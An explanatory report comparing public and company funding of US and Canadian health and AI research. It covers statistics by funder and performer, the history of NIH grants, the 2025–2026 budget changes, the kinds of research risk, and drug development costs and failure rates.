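# Public and private funding of health and AI research: who backs riskier work and who benefits

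## Who pays for research, who carries it out, and what counts as risk

Research and development (R&D) is work to gain new knowledge or to turn knowledge into new or better products. Governments, companies, universities and charities all pay for R&D and carry some of it out. R&D spending in the United States reached about $993 billion in 2024, and companies paid for roughly three-quarters of it.

People have long argued about what public and company money each contribute to medicine and artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that companies back the riskier work because they can afford to lose money in pursuit of large rewards. Others hold that taxpayers fund the uncertain early years and companies invest once the prospects look good. A third view is that the source of the money matters less than the rules attached to it, such as how soon a scientist must show results. People on all sides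 use the same words, especially "risk", to mean different things.

### Funders, performers and types of research

A funder pays for research and a performer carries it out. A drug company that runs its own laboratories is both. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, also has laboratories, but it gives most of its money to scientists elsewhere, mainly in universities. The shares of research credited to government and industry therefore depend on whether it is counted by funder or by performer, and people arguing about "government research" or "industry research" often switch between the two.

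The US figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation (NSF). NCSES surveys the organisations that fund and carry out research, and sorts both groups into businesses, the federal government, state and local governments, universities, and nonprofit organisations. Federally funded research and development centers, such as the Department of Energy's national laboratories, run on federal money but are administered by universities, companies or nonprofit organisations. NCSES counts the work done at these centers, of which there are currently 42, as research carried out by the federal government.

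Statisticians also sort research by its aim. They use definitions from the *Frascati Manual* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) restates. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to acquire new knowledge, with no particular use in view. Applied research is original investigation with a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. In cancer medicine, a study of how immune cells recognise foreign proteins would be basic research. A search for an antibody that frees those cells to attack a tumour would be applied research, and working out a dose and a manufacturing process for the antibody would be development.

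The aim alone decides the category. Difficulty does not enter into it, and neither does the likelihood of failure.

### How the money changes hands

A grant is money for a proposed project, and the scientist owes the funder no product in return. For example, to get an R01, the standard NIH grant for a single investigator's project, a scientist writes a proposal, a panel of specialists scores it (this is peer review), and the agency decides largely based on the scores. When the grant runs out, the scientist may compete for another round. Nobody has to repay the money if the experiments fail. Failure can still hurt the scientist, because losing outside funding can close a laboratory and put its staff out of work (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*).

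Under a research contract, the funder is a client who orders a piece of work. According to Statistics Canada's *Survey on Research Activities and Commercialization of Intellectual Property in Higher Education* (2025), the client pays the whole cost and may get exclusive use of the intellectual property, whereas the parties to a partnership typically share the cost over a longer period and develop the intellectual property together.

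Statisticians call research intramural when the funder's own staff do it and extramural when the funder pays outsiders to do it. Most company research is intramural. Managers choose the projects and can stop them at any time, so company scientists don't have to apply for five-year grants but also lack the security such grants provide.

An equity investor buys a share of a company rather than a piece of research. If the company fails, the investor usually loses the stake, and if it succeeds, the investor owns part of its value. Young biotechnology and AI companies often pay their scientists with money raised this way. Venture capital is the money that specialist investors put into young companies. It came to 354 billion dollars worldwide in 2024, about half its 2021 peak, and 60 percent of it went to firms based in the United States, according to the National Science Board's *The State of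 U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Only part of that is research spending, since start-ups also pay for sales, offices and lawyers. The national accounts of R&D count the start-up as the funder of any research it does with its investors' money.

Philanthropic awards come from charities and foundations, which are private but do not seek profit. Many of these awards work like grants, but some fund a person instead of a project, as when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints a scientist as one of its investigators.

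### Whom each funder answers to

Public agencies answer to legislators and, through them, to voters. In the United States, according to NCSES, their authority to commit research money comes mostly from appropriations that congressional committees decide. Each agency also supports particular fields. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), the NSF supports basic research and education in the nonmedical sciences and engineering, so a cancer researcher would normally apply to the NIH.

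Public research funding depends on politicians, who can cut it. According to the OECD (2026), the US government's R&D budget fell by 7.9 percent after inflation in 2025. All 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs the NSF, were dismissed in April 2026, ten days before the board's biennial report on American science came out (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals*). Dependence on politicians may also discourage risk-taking. Azoulay and Greenblatt write that officials who must justify their spending to politicians may prefer a steady run of modest successes to a string of failures with one extraordinary result.

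Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that corporations' fiduciary duty to shareholders leads them to put profit and reputation ahead of social good or the benefit of patients. The AAU, the association of leading American research universities, argues that market incentives steer private money towards applied research and development, where the path to a return is clearer. Its members depend on federal grants and so have an interest in making this argument, but the spending figures support it at least in part.

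A foundation must follow the purposes its founders set out in its charter. It has no voters or shareholders to satisfy, and with an endowment it can wait decades for a result. Foundations supply only a small share of research money, however. Nonprofit organisations of all kinds paid for $25 billion of the $993 billion that Americans spent on R&D in 2024.

These mandates limit what a funder can easily justify, but they don't reliably predict what it funds. Companies pay for about a third of American basic research, and federal agencies devote about half of their R&D commitments to development.

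### Where the money goes in the United States

US R&D spending in 2024 was an estimated $993 billion, of which $668 billion (67 percent) went to experimental development, $180 billion (18 percent) to applied research and $145 billion (15 percent) to basic research, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026) breaks down the same total by funder and by performer.

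| Sector, 2024 | Paid for (billion dollars) | Share | Carried out (billion dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 743.0 | 75% | 769.0 | 77% |
| Federal government | 185.9 | 19% | 81.0 | 8% |
| Universities | 31.8 | 3% | 110.3 | 11% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 25.4 | 3% | 32.3 | 3% |
| State and local government | 7.3 | 1% | 0.8 | under 1% |

The federal government pays for more than twice as much research as it carries out, while universities carry out more than three times as much as they pay for. Federal funding of university research accounts for much of both differences.

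In 1964 the federal government paid for two-thirds of American R&D, and business spending did not overtake federal spending until 1980. Federal spending nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, while company spending grew many times over. Companies also fund more of their own research than they used to. Businesses funded 88 percent of corporate R&D in 2023, up from about 81 percent in 2011, while the federal share fell from about 11 percent to about 4, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026), which reports work by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

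For basic research, by contrast, the federal government is still the largest funder. It provided 58.8 billion dollars in 2024, about 41 percent of the total, and business came second with 34 percent. In 2000 the federal share was 58 percent and the business share was 19 percent. Companies still spend only about one dollar in fifteen of their R&D money on basic research, compared with nearly one in three for the federal government.

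NCSES asks directly what type of research federal money funds, but it uses a model to divide the total for non-federal basic research among the other funders. The 34 percent for business is therefore less certain than the 41 percent for the government. The agencies' own records also show a smaller share of federal money going to basic research than the performers' reports do. Of the 194 billion dollars that agencies committed to R&D in fiscal 2024, they classed 24 percent as basic research, 27 percent as applied research and 49 percent as development.

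Defence accounts for much of that development. The Department of Defense made half of all federal R&D commitments that year, and 56 billion of its 98 billion dollars went to businesses. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, committed 49 billion dollars, 27 billion of it to universities. A claim about "public funding" that is true of one department can therefore be false of the other.

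### Canada's money, by funder and performer

Khan and colleagues used Statistics Canada data for 2024 to compile a table showing how much research money went from each funder to each performer in Canada, in billions of Canadian dollars.

| Who carried it out | From federal and provincial governments | From industry | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutions | 3.19 | – | – |
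| Universities | 5.79 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Companies | 2.16 | 25.1 | – |
| Total | 11.32 | 26.4 | 9.1 |

Of every 100 dollars that industry spent on research, 95 stayed in industry and between 4 and 5 reached a university. Of every 100 dollars that governments spent, 51 went to universities, 28 to their own institutions and 19 to companies. A university scientist in Canada is therefore far more likely to receive public money than company money, even though companies spend more than twice as much as governments.

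The universities' own 9.1 billion is harder to classify as public or private because it comes out of their general income, which includes tuition, endowments and operating support from the provinces. Some of it is indirectly public money, so the table probably understates what taxpayers contribute.

Khan and colleagues give a plausible national total of 54 billion dollars but describe it as funding for natural sciences and engineering, when it most likely covers every field. In Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic expenditures on research and development* (2024), natural sciences and engineering took 46.9 billion of the 51.7 billion dollars that Canada spent in 2022, and the social sciences, humanities and arts took the other 4.8 billion. At the time, the agency expected spending of 55.0 billion across all fields for 2024. If 54 billion of that had gone to natural sciences and engineering,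 only about one billion would have remained for everything else. The three entries in the table's row for universities also add up to about 16 billion, close to the 18.1 billion that universities spent in all fields in 2022. The table's columns add up to about 47 billion rather than 54, presumably because it leaves out nonprofit and foreign funders, both of which Statistics Canada counts.

Newer data have changed the totals. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic expenditures on research and development* (2025) gives a final figure of 57.4 billion dollars for 2023, up from the preliminary estimate of 53.1 billion published a year earlier. The Government of Nova Scotia's *Research and Development Spending 2023 (Final), 2024 (Preliminary) & 2025 (Intentions)* (2025) gives revised national totals of 55.7 billion for 2024 and 58.6 billion planned for 2025. Because revisions can change a single year's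 total by four billion, the proportions in the table are safer to rely on than the amounts.

In 2024 the US federal government spent 43 percent of its R&D money in its own laboratories and research centers, 31 percent in universities and 19 percent in companies. Companies get the same share as in Canada, but American universities get a much smaller share and government laboratories a larger one.

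Companies carry out most research in other wealthy countries as well. The OECD puts their share at 73 percent across its member countries in 2024, up from 67 percent in 2010. Canada's share was lower, at 59 percent in 2022. *超3.9万亿元！我国研发经费投入规模持续加大* (刘, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, lists 78.9 percent for Japan, 77.6 for the United States, 77.4 for China, 68.2 for Germany and 66 for France. Although the company shares in China and the United States are similar, basic research makes up only 7.2 percent of R&D in China, about half the American proportion.

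### What counts as risk

None of these tables measures risk. People often use basic research as a proxy for it, reasoning that work with no use in view is the least certain to pay off. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, shows how imprecise this proxy is. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the project was very likely to succeed from the start, because sequencing methods were already so advanced, and that scientists expected its results to matter a great deal.

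Researchers have no agreed definition of risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt use the word to mean uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, and they divide it into several kinds, following the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan.

Scientific risk is the chance that an idea will not work, no matter who tries it. Early research on cancer immunotherapy, which turns the patient's immune system against a tumour, carried a great deal of this risk. Many doubted that a treatment could attack cancer cells without harming normal tissue.

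Execution risk is the chance that a team cannot carry out its plan even though the idea is sound. For example, when scientists set out to make human insulin in bacteria in the late 1970s, they already knew how to splice genes, but they still had to sequence the right gene, get the cells to produce the protein and make it fold correctly.

The insulin work also carried competitive risk, the chance that someone else would succeed first. Genentech, then a very young company, was racing a group at the University of California, San Francisco, and whichever finished second stood to lose much of the credit even if its work was just as good.

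Career risk falls on the scientist. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, found that handwashing by doctors prevented deaths in maternity wards. The idea was simple to test, but it contradicted settled medical opinion, and his standing suffered.

This list of scientific risks omits commercial risk, the chance that a working product does not earn back its cost. Commercial risk matters a great deal to companies. Pfizer's inhaled insulin, Exubera, won approval from US regulators in 2006 and worked as designed, but few doctors prescribed it. Pfizer stopped selling it in 2007 and took a charge of 2.8 billion dollars.

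A project with more of one kind of risk can have less of another. Immunotherapy had high scientific risk but, in Azoulay and Greenblatt's judgement, less competitive risk than insulin, because fewer groups were pursuing it. They also warn against treating novelty as a sign of risk, because a scientist can do something new that is quite safe, or something risky that others have tried before.

The same failure also hurts some people more than others. A funder with thousands of unrelated projects can easily absorb a failed one, while the scientist who ran it may lose their laboratory. Society can still benefit from a failed experiment because others can learn from it, but the company that paid for it may learn no more than its rivals do.

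Khan and colleagues write that industry funders are often willing to endorse riskier proposals in the hope of high rewards, but the sentence doesn't specify the kind of risk. The rewards they have in mind are financial, which suggests commercial risk. A public agency that funds a study of an obscure protein takes no commercial risk, because it never meant to sell anything, but it may take a great deal of scientific risk.

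Even when observers agree on which kind of risk to compare, they can correctly reach different conclusions about who takes more of it, depending on how they measure it. Suppose a company spends 300 million dollars on the final trial of a drug that has a 60 percent chance of working, and an agency spends 2 million on an idea with a 10 percent chance. Both are taking scientific risk. The agency's project is far more likely to fail, and its expected loss is 90 cents per dollar spent, compared with 40 cents for the company. But the company's total expected loss is 120 million dollars, compared with 1.8 million for the agency.

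## How the United States came to fund health research

The arrangement in that example, where an agency backs an uncertain idea and a company pays for the final trial, took shape in the United States only after the Second World War. Before the war, the federal government ran a few medical laboratories but rarely paid anyone else to do research. Drug companies and a few foundations did so instead. By 1934, the Rockefeller Foundation provided two-thirds of all American funding for medical and public health research, according to Tabor's *The origins of NIH medical research grants* (2022).

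That share almost certainly leaves out the companies' own laboratories. Americans spent roughly $45 million on biomedical research in 1940, of which companies provided about $25 million, philanthropy $17 million and the federal government $3 million. Congress had renamed the government's Hygienic Laboratory the National Institute of Health in 1930 (the plural came later). In 1938 the National Cancer Institute began a small programme of grants to outside scientists.

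### Wartime contracts

In 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development to direct civilian research for the military, and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge. Its medical arm, the Committee on Medical Research, spent nearly $25 million over four years. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes this as the government's first substantial investment in medical research, and estimates that it cost about as much as four hours of wartime military operations.

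The committee took its priorities from the military and asked universities, hospitals and companies for proposals. Panels of outside specialists gave each proposal a letter grade, and the committee usually followed their advice. It signed contracts instead of giving grants because contracts let it set goals and control the work, even though nobody knew in advance what a study would find. Its staff could add money to projects that were going well and end those that were not.

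Penicillin was the committee's best-known success. At the start of the war, manufacturers could not make enough to treat a single patient. The committee persuaded companies to take part, passed technical information between them and a Department of Agriculture laboratory, and paid for the clinical trials. It then worked with the War Production Board to increase output, and by the end of the war there was enough for all Allied troops and for civilians.

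The committee's overall record during the war was mixed, but Gross and Sampat find that it had large effects afterwards. The kinds of drugs it had worked on yielded significantly more new products in the 1950s and 1960s, and companies that had held its contracts cited academic science more often in their patents. They do not credit the committee with the whole post-war boom. It was the first big public programme in American medicine, and it paid for applied research, trials and manufacturing help as well as laboratory science, doing much of this alongside companies.

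### Bush's case for public science

In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush argued that in peacetime the government should pay for basic research in universities and interfere with it as little as possible.

*Taking Stock*, Sampat's history of NIH policy, sets out the reasoning. Many wartime advances had relied on basic research from before the war, so a country that neglected basic research would eventually run out of findings to apply. Industry would pay for applied research but would spend too little on basic research. Economists later explained this by appropriability, the share of a discovery's value that its funder can capture: a company that pays for a general finding cannot stop its rivals from using it. Basic research was also hard to plan, and universities were the natural place for it because teaching and research help each other. Bush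 added that medical schools had relied on endowment income, foundation grants and private gifts, and that those sources were shrinking.

When the report came out, *Time* put the cost of his plan at about $122.5 million a year. Grants to universities, medical schools and research institutes would eventually take up $90 million of that, and the plan also included scholarships for young scientists.

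Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted more central planning, more applied research and more direct political accountability. Both men wanted a single agency to fund most research, but their supporters argued for five years over its design. When Congress finally created the NSF in 1950, other agencies had already divided up the wartime research, and the new foundation was a small part of federal science. Its first grant, for $10,300, went to a cancer institute, according to the NSF.

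### The growth of NIH grants

While Congress argued, the NIH took over the 46 remaining medical contracts and, at the end of 1945, turned them into grants. It put Cassius Van Slyke, an official recovering from a heart attack, in charge of the programme. His superior expected the work to be a "left hand, lower drawer of the desk sort of activity", but Van Slyke was soon working twelve to fourteen hours a day.

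The first new grant gave the University of Utah $92,000 to study inherited muscular dystrophy, using money a senator from Utah had attached to the budget. By October 1946, according to Tabor, the NIH had funded 264 grants worth $3.9 million at 77 universities. Van Slyke promised scientists freedom from government direction, and in the early years they could change their research plans without asking permission. Panels of outside specialists judged the proposals, as they had during the war, and from about 1950 they gave each one a numerical score so that the NIH could fund the best first.

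The NIH's budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965. By 1965 this one medical agency was spending nearly eight times what Bush had proposed for basic science and scholarships in all fields combined. Prices rose much less over the same period.

Sampat attributes this growth partly to politics. After failing to win national health insurance, Mary Lasker and other campaigners turned to medical research as an easier way to improve health. Members of Congress found that voters liked it. Universities were wary of federal money in the 1940s but had become "addicted to federal support" by the 1970s, in the words of the political scientist Don Price. By around 2010, about three-quarters of the NIH's outside funding went to higher education and just over half to medical schools alone, according to *Quality of life returns from basic research*.

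Some people doubted that the money was well spent. In 1955, reviewers for the Eisenhower administration asked whether the programme had outgrown the supply of worthwhile projects, and whether it was needed in fields where charities were already active. Bush himself told Congress in 1963 that so much money would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre". A congressional committee, however, had argued in 1960 that federal spending encouraged companies and charities to spend more. Its only evidence was that federal and private spending had risen together, which could also happen if promising science attracted all the funders at once.

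### Companies overtake the government

Companies paid for about 32 percent of American biomedical research in 1980 and more than half by 1993. This was partly a return to the pre-war pattern, since companies had also been the largest funders in 1940, but the amounts were now far greater. Total spending on health research rose from $10 billion in 1982 to $26 billion in 1991 and $82 billion in 2001, according to *2005 Investment in U.S. Health Research* by Research!America, a group that campaigns for more such spending.

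The best-known study of the period, published by Hamilton Moses and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2005, found that research spending rose from $37.1 billion in 1994 to $94.3 billion in 2003. Agres's *Research funding doubles in decade* reported that spending had doubled after inflation. Companies paid for 57 percent of the 2003 total and the NIH for 28 percent. These shares had hardly changed since 1994, because company spending grew about as quickly as the NIH budget, which Congress was raising unusually fast for half of that time.

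In a 2015 follow-up in *JAMA*, Moses and colleagues found that growth in medical research spending had slowed from about 6 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 to 0.8 percent a year between 2004 and 2012. Private sources provided 58 percent of the money in 2012.

### The 2005 split

In 2004, federal agencies paid for roughly one-third of American health research, and drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for about 58 percent. Universities, charities, foundations and state governments paid for the remaining tenth or so. These shares appear in a review by Sampat (2011), *The Impact of Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research*, which took them from a 2005 study by Moses and colleagues, who had compiled them from published budgets and commercial databases. The common claim that private money paid for two-thirds of the research in 2005 and public money for one-third traces back to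 Sampat's review, but the figures are for 2004, and the private share reaches two-thirds only if all nonfederal money, including state money, counts as private.

Research!America separately estimated that U.S. health research funding totaled $111.4 billion in 2005. Companies provided $61.1 billion (55 percent), the federal government $37.3 billion (34 percent, again about a third) and everyone else $12.9 billion (12 percent).

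This estimate is deliberately an upper limit. The federal figure includes NSF spending on physics, mathematics and computer science, on the grounds that these fields contribute indirectly to health. The company figure includes $8.0 billion that members of the drug industry's main trade association spent abroad. Without that money, the companies' share falls to 51 percent and the federal share rises to 36 percent. The $12.9 billion from everyone else includes $7.8 billion of the universities' own funds, some of which originally came from taxpayers, and $2.8 billion from state and local governments.

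Later estimates show the balance moving towards companies.

| Year | Total (billion dollars) | Companies | Federal government | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 111.4 | 55% | 34% | 12% | Research!America |
| 2007 | 101 | 58% | 32% | 9% | Sampat and Azoulay |
| 2017 | about 183 | 67% | 22% | 11% | Medical Xpress |
| 2018 | 194.2 | 67% | 22% | 11% | Research!America |

The 2007 figures come from Sampat and Azoulay (2011), who used a narrower count, so their lower total does not mean that spending fell after 2005. Medical Xpress (2018) reported Research!America's shares for 2017. Between 2013 and 2018, company spending rose by $36.5 billion, or 39.3 percent, and federal spending rose by $9.1 billion, or 26.9 percent, according to Research!America (2019). The 2018 shares are calculated from these amounts and percentages. Total spending reached $245.1 billion in 2020, the first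 year of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Research!America (2022).

Companies alone now fund two-thirds of US health research, the share that people used to credit to all private funders combined. The federal government funds between a fifth and a quarter. Federal spending has not shrunk, but company spending has grown faster.

### Early science and clinical trials

Companies and the government also spend at different stages of research. Moses and colleagues found in 2005 that company spending on clinical trials had risen from $4.0 billion to $14.2 billion after inflation, while the federal balance between basic and applied research had stayed the same. Industry had shifted towards late-stage trials, partly because regulators require long trials before they approve a drug and partly because of marketing, according to KFF Health News' *Medical Research Spending Doubled Over Last 10 Years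 to $95B Annually*. The 2015 study found that the shift had continued, with companies cutting early-stage research and putting more into medical devices, biological drugs and late-stage trials.

The NIH also pays for some trials. Sampat puts clinical research at about one-third of its budget, though that category also includes studies of patients' behaviour and of how well health services work. Public money matters most for trials of drugs whose patents have expired, because a company gains little from testing a drug that its competitors can also sell.

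By a narrower measure, a much smaller share goes to work on the drugs themselves. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* traces NIH funding for research papers connected with the 387 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2019. Of the $247.3 billion total, about 85 percent supported papers on the biological targets that the drugs act on, which the study classes as basic research, and 15 percent supported papers on the drugs. Much of the research on targets would have gone ahead with no drug in mind, so the 85 percent is not the cost of discovering these drugs. The pattern still fits Moses and colleagues' finding that most public money goes to understanding disease, while companies concentrate on testing products.

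### The doubling of the NIH budget and the years after

Congress and two presidents doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, raising it by 14 to 16.5 percent every year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) tracks the budget in ordinary dollars and after inflation, which it measures with a price index for the salaries, supplies and equipment used in biomedical research. Those prices usually rise faster than prices in general.

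| Fiscal year | NIH budget (billion dollars) | In 2024 dollars (billion) | Compared with 2003, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 29.9 | −40% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 50.2 | – |
| 2015 | 30.3 | 39.0 | −22% |
| 2023 | 47.7 | 49.4 | −2% |
| 2026 | 47.5 | 45.1 | −10% |

After inflation, the doubling of the NIH budget was an increase of about two-thirds. The budget then barely grew for twelve years. It fell slightly in 2006, for the first time since 1970, and automatic spending cuts helped reduce it by 5 percent in 2013. Because prices kept rising, the NIH could buy 22 percent less research in 2015 than in 2003. Competition for grants became intense, and as early as 2005 the agency could fund only one proposal in five.

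The one large exception was the economic stimulus law of 2009, which gave the NIH more than $10 billion on top of its regular budget, an extra third. That money was temporary, and the table leaves it out.

From 2016 to 2023 Congress raised the NIH budget by 3 to 9 percent every year, and by 2023 its buying power had almost returned to the 2003 level. Its buying power has fallen since, because the budget has stayed at about $47 billion while prices have risen. The "long flat period" is therefore two flat periods with a recovery between them.

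### The proposed cut for 2026

For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, President Trump asked Congress for $27.9 billion for the NIH, 40.6 percent less than the year before. The plan would also have cut the number of NIH research institutes from 24 to eight through mergers and closures. It would have capped universities' overhead payments on each grant at 15 percent of the grant's eligible direct costs. The NIH had already tried to impose that cap in February 2025, but federal courts had blocked it.

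Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat examined what a cut of this size might have meant in the past. They used old peer-review scores to identify the grants that the NIH would not have funded with a 40 percent smaller budget, then checked whether patents on drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 cited papers from those grants. About 51 percent of the drugs had a patent citing at least one such paper, according to Sampat. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the paper, and other funders might have paid for some of the research. But for about 12 percent of the drugs, these papers made up a quarter of the cited research.

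Congress refused the cut and, in the appropriations law of February 2026, gave the NIH $47.5 billion, 1 percent more than in 2025. It left the agency's structure unchanged and renewed a rule that stops the administration from changing how the NIH pays overheads. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a newer agency that funds projects against set milestones, kept its $1.5 billion.

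### The same budget, fewer grants

Scientists still had a difficult two years. Between February and June 2025 the NIH committed $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, then hurried to spend the rest of its money before the fiscal year ended in September. A government shutdown followed from October 1 to November 11. By the end of March 2026 the agency had made 54 percent fewer competitive awards (new grants and renewals) than by the same point in fiscal 2024. It caught up over the summer, and by the end of September 2026 it had spent its whole grant budget for the second year running.

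But the number of grants the NIH awarded fell from about 64,000 in fiscal 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges, whose members include the medical schools that receive much of this money.

A change in how the NIH pays for grants explains part of the fall. The agency normally approves a project for several years but pays for one year at a time, and each further year counts as another award. Under multiyear funding, it pays for the whole project at the start. In 2025 the administration decided to set aside half of the money for new research project grants for multiyear funding.

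Suppose an institute has $16 million for new grants, and each project costs $500,000 a year for four years. If it pays for every project yearly, it can start 32. If it uses half the money to pay for projects in full upfront, that $8 million starts only four, because each costs $2 million. The other $8 million starts 16 projects paid yearly, for a total of 20.

The loss may be temporary. The four projects already have their money and need nothing from the next three budgets, so the institute can use what it saves to start others. The administration said it made the change so that less of each year's budget would go to projects from earlier years. If the total budget stays level, the number of new projects should eventually return to about where it was, but scientists who apply during the changeover have a worse chance of winning a grant.

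NIH spending on competitive research project grants paid this way rose from $964 million in 2024 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the AAMC. Their share of all competitive research project grants rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent. In 2026, Congress limited the amount to the 2025 level, and the NIH spent $1.9 billion. Standard R01 grants received 42 percent of the money in both years. Few of the grants were R01s, but R01s are larger and run longer than the exploratory grants that made up about half the number.

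The total number of awards exaggerates the drop in research. The NIH made 19 percent fewer competitive awards in 2025 than in 2024, but in 2026 it made 15,680, only 2 percent fewer than in 2024. The total still fell in 2026 because the NIH made fewer yearly continuation payments. Some projects no longer needed these payments because the NIH had already paid for them in full, so they are still running but no longer counted. Other payments were probably missing because the NIH had started fewer projects in 2025. That was a real loss of about 3,000 competitive awards compared with 2024.

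## The view that industry backs riskier work

Scientists who fail to win a public grant often turn to companies, which Khan and colleagues describe as readier to back a risky proposal. One argument for this view is that an investor shares in the gain when a risky project succeeds, however large the gain, while an official at a public agency earns nothing extra. Investors can therefore choose projects that will probably fail, as long as the few successes pay for the rest.

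### A portfolio of long shots

Suppose a company puts $50 million into each of ten projects, and each project has a 10 percent chance of returning $1 billion. Any single project will probably return nothing. But the ten together cost $500 million and return $1 billion on average, so the company's expected gain is $500 million.

The actual result could be far from the average. The chance that all ten projects fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

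| Projects that succeed | Chance | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | Loses $500 million |
| One | 39% | Gains $500 million |
| Two or more | 26% | Gains at least $1.5 billion |

A company that can survive a loss of $500 million has good reason to take this bet, and a bigger company can take it more safely by funding many such projects. With fifty, the chance of losing money falls to 11 percent. *The Health of Nations Fund* applies the same logic to drug development. Using success rates from past trials, it simulates a $12.5 billion fund that invests in many drug projects. The fund's shareholders earn an average of 12 percent a year, and they still earn 10.3 percent if every success rate is a tenth lower.

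The ten-project example assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Ten drugs aimed at the same biological target might all fail together, so dividing money among them might not reduce the company's risk much.

It also leaves out time. If the billion dollars arrives ten years after the company spends its money, and the company could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, that billion is worth about $386 million at the start. The expected gain of $500 million becomes an expected loss of about $114 million, although the odds of success haven't changed. The company breaks even if the wait is a little over seven years.

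### How often drugs fail

Drug development has odds much like those in the example. Human trials usually have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drug programmes that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Share that succeed | Left from 1,000 that start |
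|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory approval | 92% | 67 |

About one drug programme in fifteen reaches the market. Chancellor (2024) traces the commonly quoted rate of one in ten to a 2014 article that put it at 10.4 percent. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a rate of 7.9 percent three years before the latest estimate. The decline may have stopped, since IQVIA (2026) found that success rates held steady in 2025, though development times were as long as at any point in the past decade.

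These rates depend on what researchers count. The latest figures cover 10,954 programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease. A drug that a company tests against five cancers and sells for one of them therefore counts as one success and four failures, so the chance that a drug wins approval for at least one disease is higher than 6.7 percent. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that multiplying phase-by-phase rates introduces bias, so they compare the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number of approvals instead.

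Most of the scientific risk lies in Phase II, where a company learns whether its theory of the disease is right. AI has not yet clearly changed that. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, drugs that companies discovered with AI succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of Phase I trials but only about 40 percent of Phase II trials. The analysis covered only about sixty molecules, but it suggests AI has been better at designing safe molecules than at choosing the right target. IQVIA's newer comparison found a benefit for AI-enabled programmes in one segment of the industry.

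### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of a new drug differ by a factor of nine. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million and a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, cite $2.6 billion, a figure the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development published in 2014.

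Much of the difference depends on whether researchers include failed drugs. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75 percent of the cost to failures. At that rate, a company that spends $2 billion for each approved drug spends about $500 million on the successful drug itself.

Researchers also disagree about the cost of capital, meaning the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At 10 percent a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $259 million. The Tufts estimate consists of about $1.4 billion in spending and $1.2 billion in cost of capital. Economists usually count the cost of capital because investors give up those returns, even though companies never spend that money.

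The Tufts researchers also used confidential figures from drug companies, which outsiders cannot check, and companies often cite high costs to defend high prices. Estimates based on public accounts lean towards small companies with few products, because few large companies report what they spend on each drug. Development costs vary by type of drug too. By one estimate in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a drug for a rare disease costs about 23 percent as much to develop as other drugs.

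Even the lowest of these estimates, $318 million, supports the view that industry takes large risks. An agency could fund about 160 four-year grants of $500,000 a year with that money. Few public funders would spend that much on one product with a high chance of failure, but companies do so routinely. AbbVie, for example, used profits from its arthritis drug Humira to put more than $200 million into a partnership on Alzheimer's disease, a field with a long record of failure. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* suggests that high returns on cancer drugs may even have encouraged companies to start expensive trials with little chance of success.

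### The claim about medical AI

Khan and colleagues cite none of this evidence for their statement that industry endorses riskier proposals. Their only reference is Conduct Science's *Government Grant Fund Vs. Private Grant Fund*, an article on a commercial website. It lists "Private funders are risk-takers" among the advantages of private grants but offers no data or citation for the claim.

The article is also about grants, which are a small part of what companies spend on research. The private funders it covers include wealthy patrons and other donors as well as companies. It lists companies' preference for areas that bring immediate results and profits among the disadvantages. It even calls the NIH's small grants to very early-stage proposals a "bold strategy."

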